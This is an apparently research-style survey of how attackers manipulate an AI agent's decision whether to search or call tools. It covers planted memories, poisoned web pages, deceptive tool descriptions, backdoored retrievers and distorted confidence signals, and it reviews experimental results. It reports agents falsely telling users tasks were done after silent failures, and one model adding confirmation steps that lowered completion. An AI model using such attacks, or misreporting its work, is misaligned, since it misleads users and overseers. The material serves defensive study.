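# Attacks that manipulate when an AI agent decides to seek external information

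## The decision to look something up and the two ways to attack it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as a web search, reading the result, and repeating until it answers. It must decide, often several times, whether to look something up or rely on what it already has from three sources: parametric knowledge, agent memory and the context. Parametric knowledge is what the model can produce from its trained weights alone. Agent memory is the notes, facts, task records and skills saved from earlier sessions. The context is the model's current input text, including the user's request. A lookup is any step that goes beyond these sources, such as a web search, a page fetch, or a query to a database or a software library's documentation.

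An adversary can manipulate an agent's decision whether to look something up in two ways. They can keep the agent from checking something false in its memory, or get it to consult a web page or tool they control.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) point out in *Before Retrieval Begins* that research on tool safety mostly examines what happens after a tool call. They use the term "tool admission" for the earlier step, when the model decides to call a tool and has not yet seen its output. Much of the evidence about attacks on that decision is indirect, because it comes from experiments with other aims, such as planting false memories or hiding instructions in web pages.

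### The agent loop, step by step

Suppose a staff member asks a shop's customer-service agent how many days a customer has to return a laptop. The agent has notes from earlier sessions and a tool that searches the shop's policy database.

1. The request arrives. Some systems first compare it with a cache of earlier answers, and if the new question resembles an old one closely enough, they return the old answer. In that case the cache has made the choice. The model never runs, and no lookup takes place.

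2. The agent recalls memory. In many systems a retriever does this, a component that ranks stored entries by their match to the request and returns the top few. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes matching by similarity of meaning or by keyword. Other systems leave the reading to the model but tell it when to read. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, the company's interface automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else. So a rule in the surrounding software prompts the recall, and either the retriever or the model picks the entries.

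3. The model makes the first decision to look something up. It either writes an answer or writes a structured request for a tool. By default Claude makes this choice on every turn, and Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the rule of thumb: it calls a tool when the request fits the tool's described capability and the answer "isn't already in context". A recalled note about return periods would seem to meet that last condition, whether or not the note is true.

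4. The model chooses a tool. It goes by the tool description, the name and text by which a tool presents itself, which often comes from a third party. The model has little else to go on. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, Claude receives only a tool's description, the format for its inputs and the results it returns, never the code behind it.

5. The result comes back. The model runs nothing itself; the surrounding software executes the request and puts the output into the context. For a search, a search engine or a retriever has by now chosen which passages the agent will read.

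6. The model makes the stopping decision: search again, or answer. The software usually sets an upper limit. When Claude searches on Anthropic's own servers, for instance, the loop pauses after a fixed number of rounds and hands the unfinished work back to the developer's program.

7. The agent answers.

8. The agent may write to memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four routes. An explicit instruction can tell the agent to store something. A standing policy in the system prompt, the developer's own instructions, can ask it to save whatever seems relevant. The agent can condense a long history into a summary when the context fills up or the session ends. And it can turn a completed task into a reusable skill.

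The last step feeds the second, so a wrong answer about laptops, once stored, can come back next month as a memory. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes an everyday example of such a store, where the company's coding agent writes and keeps notes based on a user's corrections and preferences.

Developers can decide whether a model seeks information instead of leaving the choice to the model. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists settings that force Claude to use some tool, force it to use a particular one, or forbid all of them, although forced calls don't work with Claude Mythos Preview or when a model runs in its thinking mode. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the model's internal state before the model starts writing and estimates whether the task needs a tool. It compares the estimate with a threshold, then starts the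 model's reply with a sentence steering it toward or away from using one. An attacker can use a false memory to persuade a model to skip an optional search, but not to override software that forces one. However, a forced search also ensures that the model receives whatever an attacker has planted in the source.

Agents use retrievers both to recall memories and to search documents. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*. An encoder turns the query and every document into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A similarity function then scores each document against the query, and the retriever returns the k documents with the highest scores, without checking whether they are true.

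### A simple model of the choice

Decision theory has an old way of thinking about when information is worth having. *ToolGate* (2026), which deals with agents that work on images, traces it to a 1966 paper by Howard and applies it to tool calls: an agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. In symbols, look something up when

(p_after − p_before) × V > c

Here p_before is the agent's estimate of its chance of answering correctly without the lookup, and p_after is its estimate with the lookup. V is the value of a right answer, and c is the time, money or effort the lookup takes.

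Suppose V = 10, c = 1 and p_after = 0.9, and the agent has a vague idea of the shop's return policy, so p_before = 0.6. The expected gain from searching the database is (0.9 − 0.6) × 10 = 3, which is more than c, so the agent searches. If an attacker has planted a false note in the agent's memory that confidently states a return period, the agent's estimate of p_before rises to 0.85. The expected gain falls to 0.5, which is less than c, so the agent answers from the note.

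The note is wrong, so the agent's actual chance of answering correctly from it is close to zero. Searching would have produced a gain of about 9, nine times the cost. The agent therefore sees the least reason to search when searching would help most. The false note does not have to be fully convincing. With these numbers, the agent stops searching once it believes its accuracy is at least 0.8, because it then expects a gain of at most 0.1 times 10, which only equals the cost.

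The same inequality implies that an agent that would have answered directly will search if an attack lowers its confidence in what it knows, exaggerates how reliable a source is, or makes the lookup seem easier or the question more important than it is.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) writes the rule in another form, penalizing retrieval with a discount. An answer that follows a retrieval earns only a fraction γ of full reward, so the agent should retrieve when p_after × γ is at least p_before. With γ = 0.9, the example comes out the same way. Since p_after × γ is 0.81, the agent should retrieve when p_before is 0.6 but not when it is 0.85.

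Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, split the decision to use a tool into need (can the model do the task adequately alone?), utility (how much does the tool improve or worsen the result?) and affordability (is the change worth the cost?). They measure the true values by running each task once without the tool and once with the tool required, then compare these with the values implied by the model's own behavior. They observe that a model that already answers perfectly can gain nothing from a tool, so need limits utility. They also observe that judging need requires knowledge of only the model and the task, while judging utility also requires knowledge of the tool. On this account, a false memory distorts the agent's judgment of need, and a flattering tool description distorts its judgment of utility, where the agent has less to check the claim against.

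The inequality illustrates the decision but does not describe what language models compute. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) calls the mechanism behind the choice "poorly understood". Two studies also give direct evidence that models depart from the rule. Ding and colleagues found that agents did not follow the best policy unaided, and Wu and colleagues found that models misjudge both need and utility. The inequality is still useful for sorting attacks by which quantity they distort.

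### Suppressed and induced lookups

A suppressed lookup is one the agent would have made but skips because of an attacker's influence. In the example, the false note suppresses the search of the policy database. An induced lookup is one the agent makes because of an attacker's influence, such as a visit to a web page it had no other reason to open.

Both definitions are hard to test because they compare what the agent did with what it would have done without the attack. *ToolGate* describes a similar difficulty for tool calls in general: a single run shows what happened after the call or after skipping it, but not both. A log of a suppressed lookup looks like a log of any question the agent thought too easy to search for. To show that an attack changed the decision, an experimenter has to run the same task with and without the attack and count the lookups. Many studies report only an attack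 success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reached a stated goal. If that goal is a wrong answer, the rate doesn't show whether the agent searched less, searched more, or searched as usual and believed what it found.

Changing the decision is also only half of what an attacker needs. Nawal and colleagues separate the two halves with a simple identity, which they use to study how models handle harmful requests from users:

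P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

The same arithmetic applies if harm means a wrong answer that suits a third party. Suppressing a lookup moves probability from the first term to the second. If the agent's memory is right, this does no damage and saves a search. The attacker benefits only if the agent then relies on something false. Inducing a lookup moves probability from the second term to the first, and the attacker benefits only if the agent believes or obeys what it reads.

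That second step often fails. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, observe that an agent may retrieve a manipulated page without any effect on its final answer. They tested 13 models and made the first search in each attacked task return planted material, but the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's recommendation still ranged from 0.0% to 31.4%. Memory attacks require more steps. Dash and colleagues list three: the agent has to write to memory, the attacker has to control what it writes, and a later session has to retrieve the entry and act on it. To suppress a lookup, the agent must also consider the entry good enough that it doesn't need to check.

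The one exception is an attack meant to waste time and money, where the extra lookups are themselves the harm, even if the agent believes nothing it reads.

### The techniques and the attackers

Four techniques come up repeatedly. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the text a model reads to override those of the developer or user. It is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Data poisoning means corrupting the data used to train a model or the data a system retrieves from. Memory poisoning puts false or malicious entries into an agent's memory, where they affect later sessions. A backdoor is a behavior trained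 into a model to appear only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because the model performs normally without the trigger.

NIST sorts attackers by what they control: training data, the queries they send, the resources a model reads while running, or the model itself. Dividing the resources further is useful for attacks on lookups and gives six attacker positions.

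- Someone who controls a web page can reach any agent that searches the open web. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish pages and get them to rank for the relevant searches, but who cannot alter the search engine, take over government sites or Wikipedia, or see the agent's instructions and memory.

- A document gives an attacker a way into more closed settings. It might be an email, a shared file, or an entry in the collection that a company's retriever searches. The attacker whom Dash and colleagues study has no access to the memory store, doesn't know which model is running and cannot pose as the user, yet can still get entries into memory through the pages, documents, emails and tool outputs that the agent processes in its normal work.

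- The author of a tool listing writes the name and description that the agent reads before it makes any call. This attacker can therefore influence whether the agent looks something up as well as where, and afterwards may also control what the tool returns.

- An ordinary user needs no special access. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) cites studies in which attackers influenced an agent's memory through normal conversation, without touching the database behind it. This threatens other people mainly where many users share one memory or one answer cache, an arrangement that Dash and colleagues leave out of their study.

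- Training data offers a slower route. NIST gives the example of datasets that consist of lists of web addresses: an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace what they host. Poisoned examples can then shape what the model believes, or plant a backdoor.

- A model file gives the attacker control over one component from the start. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, consider a provider who publishes a backdoored retriever that a victim downloads and runs over their own, untouched documents. The agent still writes its own queries and decides for itself when to stop, but it does both on the basis of passages that the attacker's retriever has selected.

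## How models decide whether to search, and what sways the decision

An attacker in any of these positions targets the decision whether to search, which developers build in one of two ways. In one design, the model decides as it writes, by beginning either an answer or a tool request. In the other, a separate gate scores how confident the model is in its answer and retrieves documents when the score falls below a threshold. The gate is easier to examine because it reduces the decision to a single number.

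### A confidence gate in detail

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, describe a gate that works from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. The model first answers the question without any documents. The software then asks it whether that answer is correct, yes or no, and reads the probability of each word instead of waiting for a reply. The confidence score is

c = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

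If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, c is 0.75. When c is below the threshold, the gate retrieves documents and the model answers again with the documents in its context. The gate scores the new answer the same way and returns the higher-scoring of the two answers.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the small open model Qwen3-4B answered 54.21% correctly without documents. Retrieving documents for every question raised accuracy by 17.77 percentage points. With its threshold at 0.1, the gate retrieved for 25% of the questions and raised accuracy by 9.09 points, about half as much. The gate's score therefore helped identify which questions needed documents.

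Raising the threshold barely changed anything, though it should have recovered most of the rest. At a threshold of 0.9, the gate still retrieved for only 30.6% of the questions. The model's confidence was at least 0.9 on the other 69.4%, but it could answer only 54.21% of the full set. So on at least 15% of all the questions, the model was wrong but nearly certain, and the gate skipped the lookup, even with no attacker involved.

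According to Xie and colleagues, reinforcement learning, the last training stage for most current models, pushes probabilities toward zero or one by rewarding good answers. After they trained the model further on examples of correct answers, the threshold began to control how often it retrieved, from 1.6% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 to 83.5% at 0.9. At 0.7, the gate retrieved for 57.6% of questions and gained 18.75 of the 19.75 points available.

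Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so a gate has to ask the model to state its confidence. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested this in July 2026 with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 3,000 questions from six benchmarks. Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The gate fetched up to five passages if the confidence was missing, unreadable or below a threshold tuned for that model. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer. The gate averaged 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. It fetched 20.4% fewer passages than constant retrieval, but the extra step of asking for a confidence raised the total text processed by 28.2%.

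The models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated. GPT-5.5 gave an average confidence of 0.849, but its final answers exactly matched the reference answer only 36.4% of the time. (Exact matching rejects some correct answers that are worded differently, so the true gap is probably smaller.) As a result, the tuned threshold for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini was 1.0, so the gate retrieved unless the model claimed complete certainty. GPT-5.5 fell below this threshold on at least 95.8% of the questions in every benchmark, while Gemini did so on only 19.0% of those in TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, an attacker trying to suppress retrieval would therefore have far more searches to suppress with GPT-5.5 than with Gemini.

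A gate can also use the model's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes a question. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes using them to estimate whether the model lacks a fact, such as the name of the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a minor English football club, or has learned several competing answers, such as the names of Chelsea's many recent coaches. The gate would retrieve when the fact is missing and make the model reason for longer when answers compete. The evidence so far is preliminary and comes from older measures of uncertainty, which beat always retrieving by 2.1 to 3.3 points on a 2023 model.

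### What commercial models do when search is optional

When the model itself decides whether to search, there is no score to inspect, so researchers have to infer the rule from its behavior. To do this, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, used a language model to generate 400 multiple-choice questions from news articles. Half ask for a fact reported on 17 or 18 November 2025, which was after the tested models' training data ended, as far as the researchers could tell. The other half are general questions on related themes, which every model answered correctly at least 98.5% of the time without searching. Each question has a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer." The researchers tested five commercial models with and without each vendor's search tool.

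Two scores, each between −1 and 1, summarize the behavior. The Net Awareness Score covers questions beyond the model's knowledge. With search available, the model gets +1 if it searches and answers correctly, and −1 if it doesn't search, unless it still answers correctly with sound reasoning. All other outcomes count as zero, and the score is the average. The Knowledge Integrity Score covers questions within the model's knowledge. The model gets +1 for a correct, soundly reasoned answer without a search, and −1 for searching or abstaining.

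GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.72 and 0.73 for awareness and 0.79 and 0.76 for integrity. Mistral Small scored 0.80 for integrity but −0.51 for awareness, because it hardly ever searched. The search rates behind these scores are easier to read:

| Model | Questions within its knowledge | Questions beyond its knowledge | Beyond, with a time cue | Beyond, without a time cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
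| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

Mistral Small searched well but too rarely. It searched on 39 of the recent-news questions and got 38 of them right. On the 152 where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although its search tool would probably have supplied the information.

The last two columns show the effect of wording. A time cue is a word or number in the question that suggests recency, such as "recent", "November" or a year. All the questions in both columns concern news that the models had presumably never seen, so a model that judged only its own knowledge should search equally often with or without a cue. But without a cue, the search rate was 16 points lower for GPT-5 mini and 22 points lower for Grok, and both models' awareness scores fell from about 0.84 to just under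 0.6. Part of the models' apparent self-knowledge is therefore a reaction to phrases that usually accompany recent events. This reaction also makes the main result look better than it should, since 117 of the 200 news questions contained a cue and only one of the 200 general questions did.

GPT-5 mini showed this pattern even though an error in the test software kept it from receiving the system prompt's instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts. That instruction would itself make models look for signs of recency, but it can't be the only cause of the pattern.

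The study has many limits, most of which Pathirage and Srijomkwan list. They ran each question once per model and condition, compared whole products that use different search engines, and defined the time cues only after seeing the results. Their detector for Gemini 2.5 Flash reported a search every time, so they discarded that result, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's frequent abstentions after searching may come from the test software. Some answer keys are wrong. Models that answered the news questions without searching were right 69% to 79% of the time, so some of these questions could be guessed and not searching was sometimes reasonable. The Knowledge Integrity Score depends heavily on another language model's rating of the stated reasons; without that rating, the three models in the table score 0.97 or more. Each test also involved only one of the many choices an agent makes.

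Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording more directly in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, which studies systems that retrieve only when they judge it necessary. They collected rewritings by people and by models that kept each question's meaning, and found that small changes in wording dramatically altered both when the systems retrieved and how accurately they answered. Larger models answered more accurately but were not correspondingly more stable. None of the rewritings came from an attacker, but the results mean that anyone who can influence how an agent's question is phrased may influence whether it searches, without having to change what the agent believes.

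### The purpose of the request

The decision also depends on what the agent is asked to do with the result. Nawal and colleagues gave seven open models a single tool that fetches a web page and put the page's address in the request. For each of 296 harmful requests, they wrote a matching harmless one that asked for a summary of the same page. Depending on the model, the page was fetched for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and 7.8% to 89.9% of the harmful ones.

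To find out what affects models' decisions to call tools, one study took 147 harmful requests that could be divided into a topic, a requested operation (such as explaining how to produce something) and a phrase asking for detail. It then replaced the topic or the operation with neutral wording, or deleted the phrase asking for detail, in every combination. Neutralizing the operation raised the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The effect of neutralizing the operation varied widely between models. It was 40.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B, slightly negative in Mistral-7B, and between 22.8 and 51.0 points in three closed models. The neutral versions also differ from the originals in vocabulary and sometimes sound less natural, so harmfulness alone may not account for the 19 points.

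This experiment varied what users asked for, not anything a third party had planted in a page, a memory or a tool description, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks. It shows that the stated purpose of a task can shift the call rate by tens of points while the tool and the page stay the same.

The same study shows why it is not enough to count calls. Its formula adds the harm that follows a call to the harm that follows no call. Mistral-7B looked the most cautious of the seven models, with calls on only 7.8% of the harmful requests. But every one of those calls led to a harmful response, and so did 64.5% of the replies it wrote without calling:

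P(harm) = 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645 ≈ 0.67

Llama-3.1-8B called the tool on 70.3% of the requests, nine times as often as the other model, but produced less harm. Its responses were harmful after 60.1% of those calls and never harmful without a call, so it responded harmfully to 42% of all requests. Ranking the two models by tool calls alone would wrongly make Llama-3.1-8B appear more harmful.

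An agent's text does not reliably show whether it decided to call the tool. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

### Recognizing a need and acting on it

Mistral Small tends to say it lacks information without searching for it, and something similar happens inside other models. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) determined separately for each model which questions required a tool. They had the model answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. Then they offered the tool and recorded whether the model used it. They tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, with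 a search tool.

The models either sought help they didn't need or failed to seek help they did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, searched on 58 of the 222 factual questions it needed help with, and on 104 that it could answer reliably alone. Even without an attacker trying to suppress searches, the four models made only 26% to 43% of the searches they needed.

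To find where the error arose, the researchers trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's hidden states. One predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether it would call the tool. Both worked to some degree, although the probe for need was noticeably weaker on factual questions than on arithmetic. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. In the late layers, at the point where the model produces its next word, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so the signal for need had little bearing on the action. When the researchers traced individual questions in two of the models, they found that in most mismatches the probe correctly predicted whether the tool was needed but the model did the opposite, which they call a knowing-doing gap.

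It may be too strong to say that the model "knows" when it needs to search, because a classifier can pick up a signal that the model itself never uses. Cheng and colleagues also showed that the signal is useful when something other than the model acts on it. When they forced a search if the probe indicated need and blocked it otherwise, the mismatch rate on new factual questions fell from 30.49% to 19.92% in Qwen3-8B and from 28.66% to 15.85% in Llama-3.1-8B.

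This complicates the simple model in which an attacker suppresses a lookup by inflating the agent's estimate of its own accuracy. If that estimate is only loosely connected to the decision to search, a false note could make a model more confident without stopping its search, and something in the context could stop the search without raising the model's confidence. Experiments need to count the checks an agent makes to show how stored experience affects checking in practice.

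### Calls that nobody needed

Models also call tools when they don't need them. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, using mathematics problems and tools that run code rather than search. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools. Six commercially available models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 0.53 tool calls per easy problem and 0.58 per hard one. With tools, their average accuracy fell from 93.20% to 86.40% on the easy problems and rose from 16.42% to 45.97% on the hard ones.

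The sorting may account for part of both changes. A problem counts as easy if the model solved it without tools, even by luck, and the model may fail it on new attempts. This bias doesn't affect the similar call rates, which suggest that difficulty has little influence on the decision.

Training seems to be one cause of unnecessary calls. When developers reward a model only for a correct final answer, it isn't penalized for calls it didn't need, and Zeng and colleagues saw the number of calls rise during such training. A reward that also counted efficiency cut calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy.

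It is unknown whether the same figures hold for web search. If they do, an attacker who wants an agent to visit a page may often be dealing with one that is already inclined to search.

### Misleading signals of confidence

If a model's confidence determines whether it searches, an attacker may be able to sway the decision by manipulating that confidence. The closest thing to a test of this is part of *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how uncertain models are when they answer with retrieved documents. It turns every task into a multiple-choice question. A statistical method then uses the model's probabilities to build a set of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. The set is smaller when the model is more confident, so its average size measures uncertainty.

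In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B its own confidence in each option from an earlier attempt, but swapped the highest score with a lower one. The question, options and documents stayed the same. With ordinary retrieval, average accuracy over eight datasets fell from about 0.63 to 0.58, and the average set grew from 2.42 options to 2.59, indicating that the model was also less certain. Nguyen and colleagues compare the false cues to a prompt injection, but such cues would not necessarily suppress a lookup. A gate that detected the added uncertainty would, if anything, retrieve more.

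A gate usually measures uncertainty before any documents are retrieved, so the runs without retrieval are the better comparison, but their results are inconclusive. The answer sets shrank on seven of the eight datasets, which may not mean that the model became more confident. They contained the right answer only 60% to 88% of the time, below the intended 90%, and a set can always be made smaller by letting it miss the right answer more often. The experiment also measured only answers and uncertainty, not decisions to retrieve.

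Other work attacks confidence directly, with mixed results. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) covers attacks by someone positioned between the user and the model. The model was more uncertain when these attacks produced a wrong answer than when it answered correctly despite them, so a gate that searches when uncertainty is high might catch some of them. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks can substantially distort the confidence a model states in words, and that most of the defenses tested did nothing or made the problem worse. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), a backdoor raised a model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions without changing its answers. In principle, such a change would trigger an unnecessary lookup, but the experiment did not include a retriever.

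No attack on a retrieval gate itself seems to have appeared yet, at least among AI preprints. Research on defenses has a similar gap. The August 2026 survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* groups protections for retrieval systems by the stage at which they act: retrieving documents, reranking them, generating an answer, or tracing an error back to its source. It has no category for the decision whether to retrieve.

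## Why stored experience makes agents stop checking

Past success is a natural reason for an agent to be confident. Agents save records of what worked so that they don't have to work it out again. An agent that has called a tool correctly once has little reason to read the documentation next time, and skipping it saves time and money. But if the tool has changed since, skipping the documentation does more harm than good. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, calls the result "stale-but-confident" memory. For example, a note about where a piece of code is kept can become wrong without any change in its wording, and a retriever will still rank it highly.

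All this can happen without an attacker, so studies of ordinary, outdated memories give a baseline for how much stored experience replaces lookups.

### A renamed field in a calendar

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built three small services for agents: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each has two versions that differ in one detail. For example, a field might have a different name, or priority 1 might be the highest priority in one version and the lowest in the other. If an agent sends a request written for the other version, the service accepts it with the usual acknowledgement and ignores any field it doesn't recognize. The agent can check before acting by searching the current documentation, or afterwards by reading back what the service stored.

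In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled a meeting and correctly put the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests". The user next asked for a security review with Grace and Erin. The tool definition in the model's context now listed "guests", but the model wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the call, dropped the unknown field and stored an event with no participants. The model then told the user that it had scheduled the review. Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and succeeded.

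Xu and colleagues ran the same final tasks under three conditions to isolate the effect of experience. Agents with no experience started with the final task. Agents with valid experience had first completed a similar task on the same version of the service, and agents with out-of-date experience had completed it on the other version. The earlier task counted only if the agent got it right. They tested each change in both directions, so neither version was always the new one. The whole study included 12,624 runs with six models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

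The results depended on where the agent could find the current rule:

| Where the current rule appears | Success, no experience | Success, valid experience | Success, out-of-date experience | Searched documentation first, no experience | Searched documentation first, out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (incomplete documentation) | 63% | 100% | 23% | 35% | 1% |
| Only in the documentation: fields or values | 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 1% |
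| Only in the documentation: meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% | 70% | 0% |
| In the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% | 25% | 6% |

In the first row, the documentation gives the range of a number but not its meaning. It might list priority as 1 to 4 without specifying which end is highest. The user explained the meaning during the earlier task but not during the final one, so agents with valid experience had information they couldn't find in the documentation. Agents without experience relied on their own assumptions. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with out-of-date experience used the old meaning in every first attempt and succeeded 40 percentage points less often than agents with no experience.

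The documentation didn't contain the answer, so skipping it didn't cause that drop. The second row is better evidence of a harmful missing lookup. Every agent without experience searched the documentation and succeeded. With out-of-date experience, only 1% searched and 26% succeeded, although one search would have found the answer. In the last row, the agent had the current field names in front of it and needed no lookup, but still repeated the old usage in 69% of first attempts. Experience therefore makes agents search less and leads them to copy an old call even when they can see that the tool has changed.

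Valid experience reduced searches just as strongly. In both arms with experience, at most 6% of runs began with a documentation search. Skipping the search is efficient when the experience is valid. With incomplete documentation, for example, agents with valid experience needed 3.1 model calls per task, compared with 5.1 for agents without experience. In the simple model of the decision, earlier success raises the agent's estimate of being right without a lookup, and the agent cannot tell from its own record that the estimate is now wrong.

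The models' written reasoning fits this account. When models wrote something before their first attempt, they planned to check the documentation in 69% of runs without stored experience, 6% with valid experience and 9% with out-of-date experience. They mentioned the earlier task about equally often whether the experience was valid (24%) or out of date (25%). In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the tool definition no longer listed a field but kept the field anyway, writing "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

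The user would rarely have found out that a run had failed, because the agent usually reported that the task was done. Among failed runs with out-of-date experience, this happened in 347 of 348 when the documentation was complete and in 405 of 438 when it was incomplete.

### Which checks disappear

With stored experience, the agents stopped checking before they acted, but they still read back the stored result, which is also a lookup. When documentation was incomplete, they did this about equally often in all three arms: 33% of runs without experience, 32% with valid experience and 30% with out-of-date experience.

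Results varied widely around those averages from model to model. Qwen3.8-Flash read back its work after every first attempt. When the tool definition listed the current fields or values, Qwen3.8-Flash used the old version in 88% of runs with out-of-date experience but corrected the error every time. MiniMax-M3 never read back its work in those runs and succeeded in 5% of them. Across all six models in similar runs, agents that used the old version recovered in 94 of 97 cases when they read back the result and failed in 183 of 184 when they didn't.

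The harm from out-of-date experience also depends on what kind of change occurred. Versions of the mail client differed in whether a reply went to the sender or to everyone by default. Agents with out-of-date experience set the recipients explicitly, so this change did not harm them.

More experience made agents less likely to succeed after a silent change. With complete documentation, the success rate was 46% after one earlier task in the conversation, 33% after three and 26% after ten. The share of runs in which the agent searched before its first attempt fell from 4% to zero.

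Xu and colleagues also compared ways of storing experience, using final tasks that depended on something the user had said earlier. Out-of-date experience lowered success by 53 points relative to valid experience when the earlier conversation was still in context. It lowered success by 20 to 30 points when the agent instead had its own notes, a few entries retrieved from those notes, or a reusable script with a note. Agents with these forms of memory searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents that had the conversation. The experiment doesn't explain the difference, but it suggests that agents treat a note as less reliable than a complete example of a successful call.

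Success after a silent change was 46% when the agent had done the earlier task itself and 58% when the researchers had written that task for it. A record can therefore mislead an agent even if it doesn't come from the agent's own work, which matters for attackers who plant entries in memory. But when the written history included a step that read back the result, the agents copied that step, reading back their work in 84% of runs and succeeding in 88%.

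The percentages would probably differ in a real product. The services were artificial, the tasks were short, and every agent ran in the same minimal loop, without the planning or verification steps that some products add. Each change affected one detail, whereas real updates often change several things and may produce an error that alerts the agent. The comparison between the valid and out-of-date arms is stronger evidence, because they differ only in the version on which the agent gained its experience.

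### When the correct information is already in view

A lookup helps only if the agent believes what it finds. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested whether four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, follow a tool's result or a conflicting memory. In a typical scenario, a calendar tool lists a meeting in Room B, while an old note in memory lists it in Room A. The "tool" is a line of text already in the prompt, so the experiment measures which source the model follows, not whether it decides to look something up.

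When the note was plainly old, the smallest model followed it 19% of the time and the other three almost never did. The researchers then made the note look progressively more current, and at the highest level the models followed it in 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of cases, in order of size. In a separate analysis of the note's label, date, source and position, a newer date raised reliance on the note by 52 and 56 points in the two larger models, but by only 26 and 15 in the two smaller ones. A date one day newer than the tool's was enough to raise reliance. The larger models were better at reading dates, which may be why a misleading date affected them more.

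The three smaller models followed the same wrong information more often when it was labeled as a document than when it was labeled as a memory, and the largest showed no significant difference. These results therefore don't show that models are especially likely to follow information labeled as memory. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the results also don't show what a frontier model would do.

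Models can also fail to use a memory that is correct. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents customer-support, IT and personal-assistant tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions, such as an agreed refund. In the hardest tasks, the fact had changed and the agent needed the latest value. A retriever found the correct value in 55 of these tasks, but GPT-4.1 mini did not act on it in 25 of them (45%). The old and new values often appeared side by side with nothing to show which was newer.

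The true figure may be somewhat lower than 45%, because the scoring program sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted. "Ignored" also covers both agents that picked the old value and agents that asked the user which value was right, which is a way of checking.

Claude Opus 4.8 was even more cautious. Given full transcripts of the earlier sessions, it completed 75% of the customer-support tasks with updated facts, while the three models in the main study completed all of them. It quoted the remembered refund amounts correctly but asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for them was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. Here memory led the model to seek a check rather than skip one, but this was a single small test, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed every task under the same conditions.

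### Agents that look in both places

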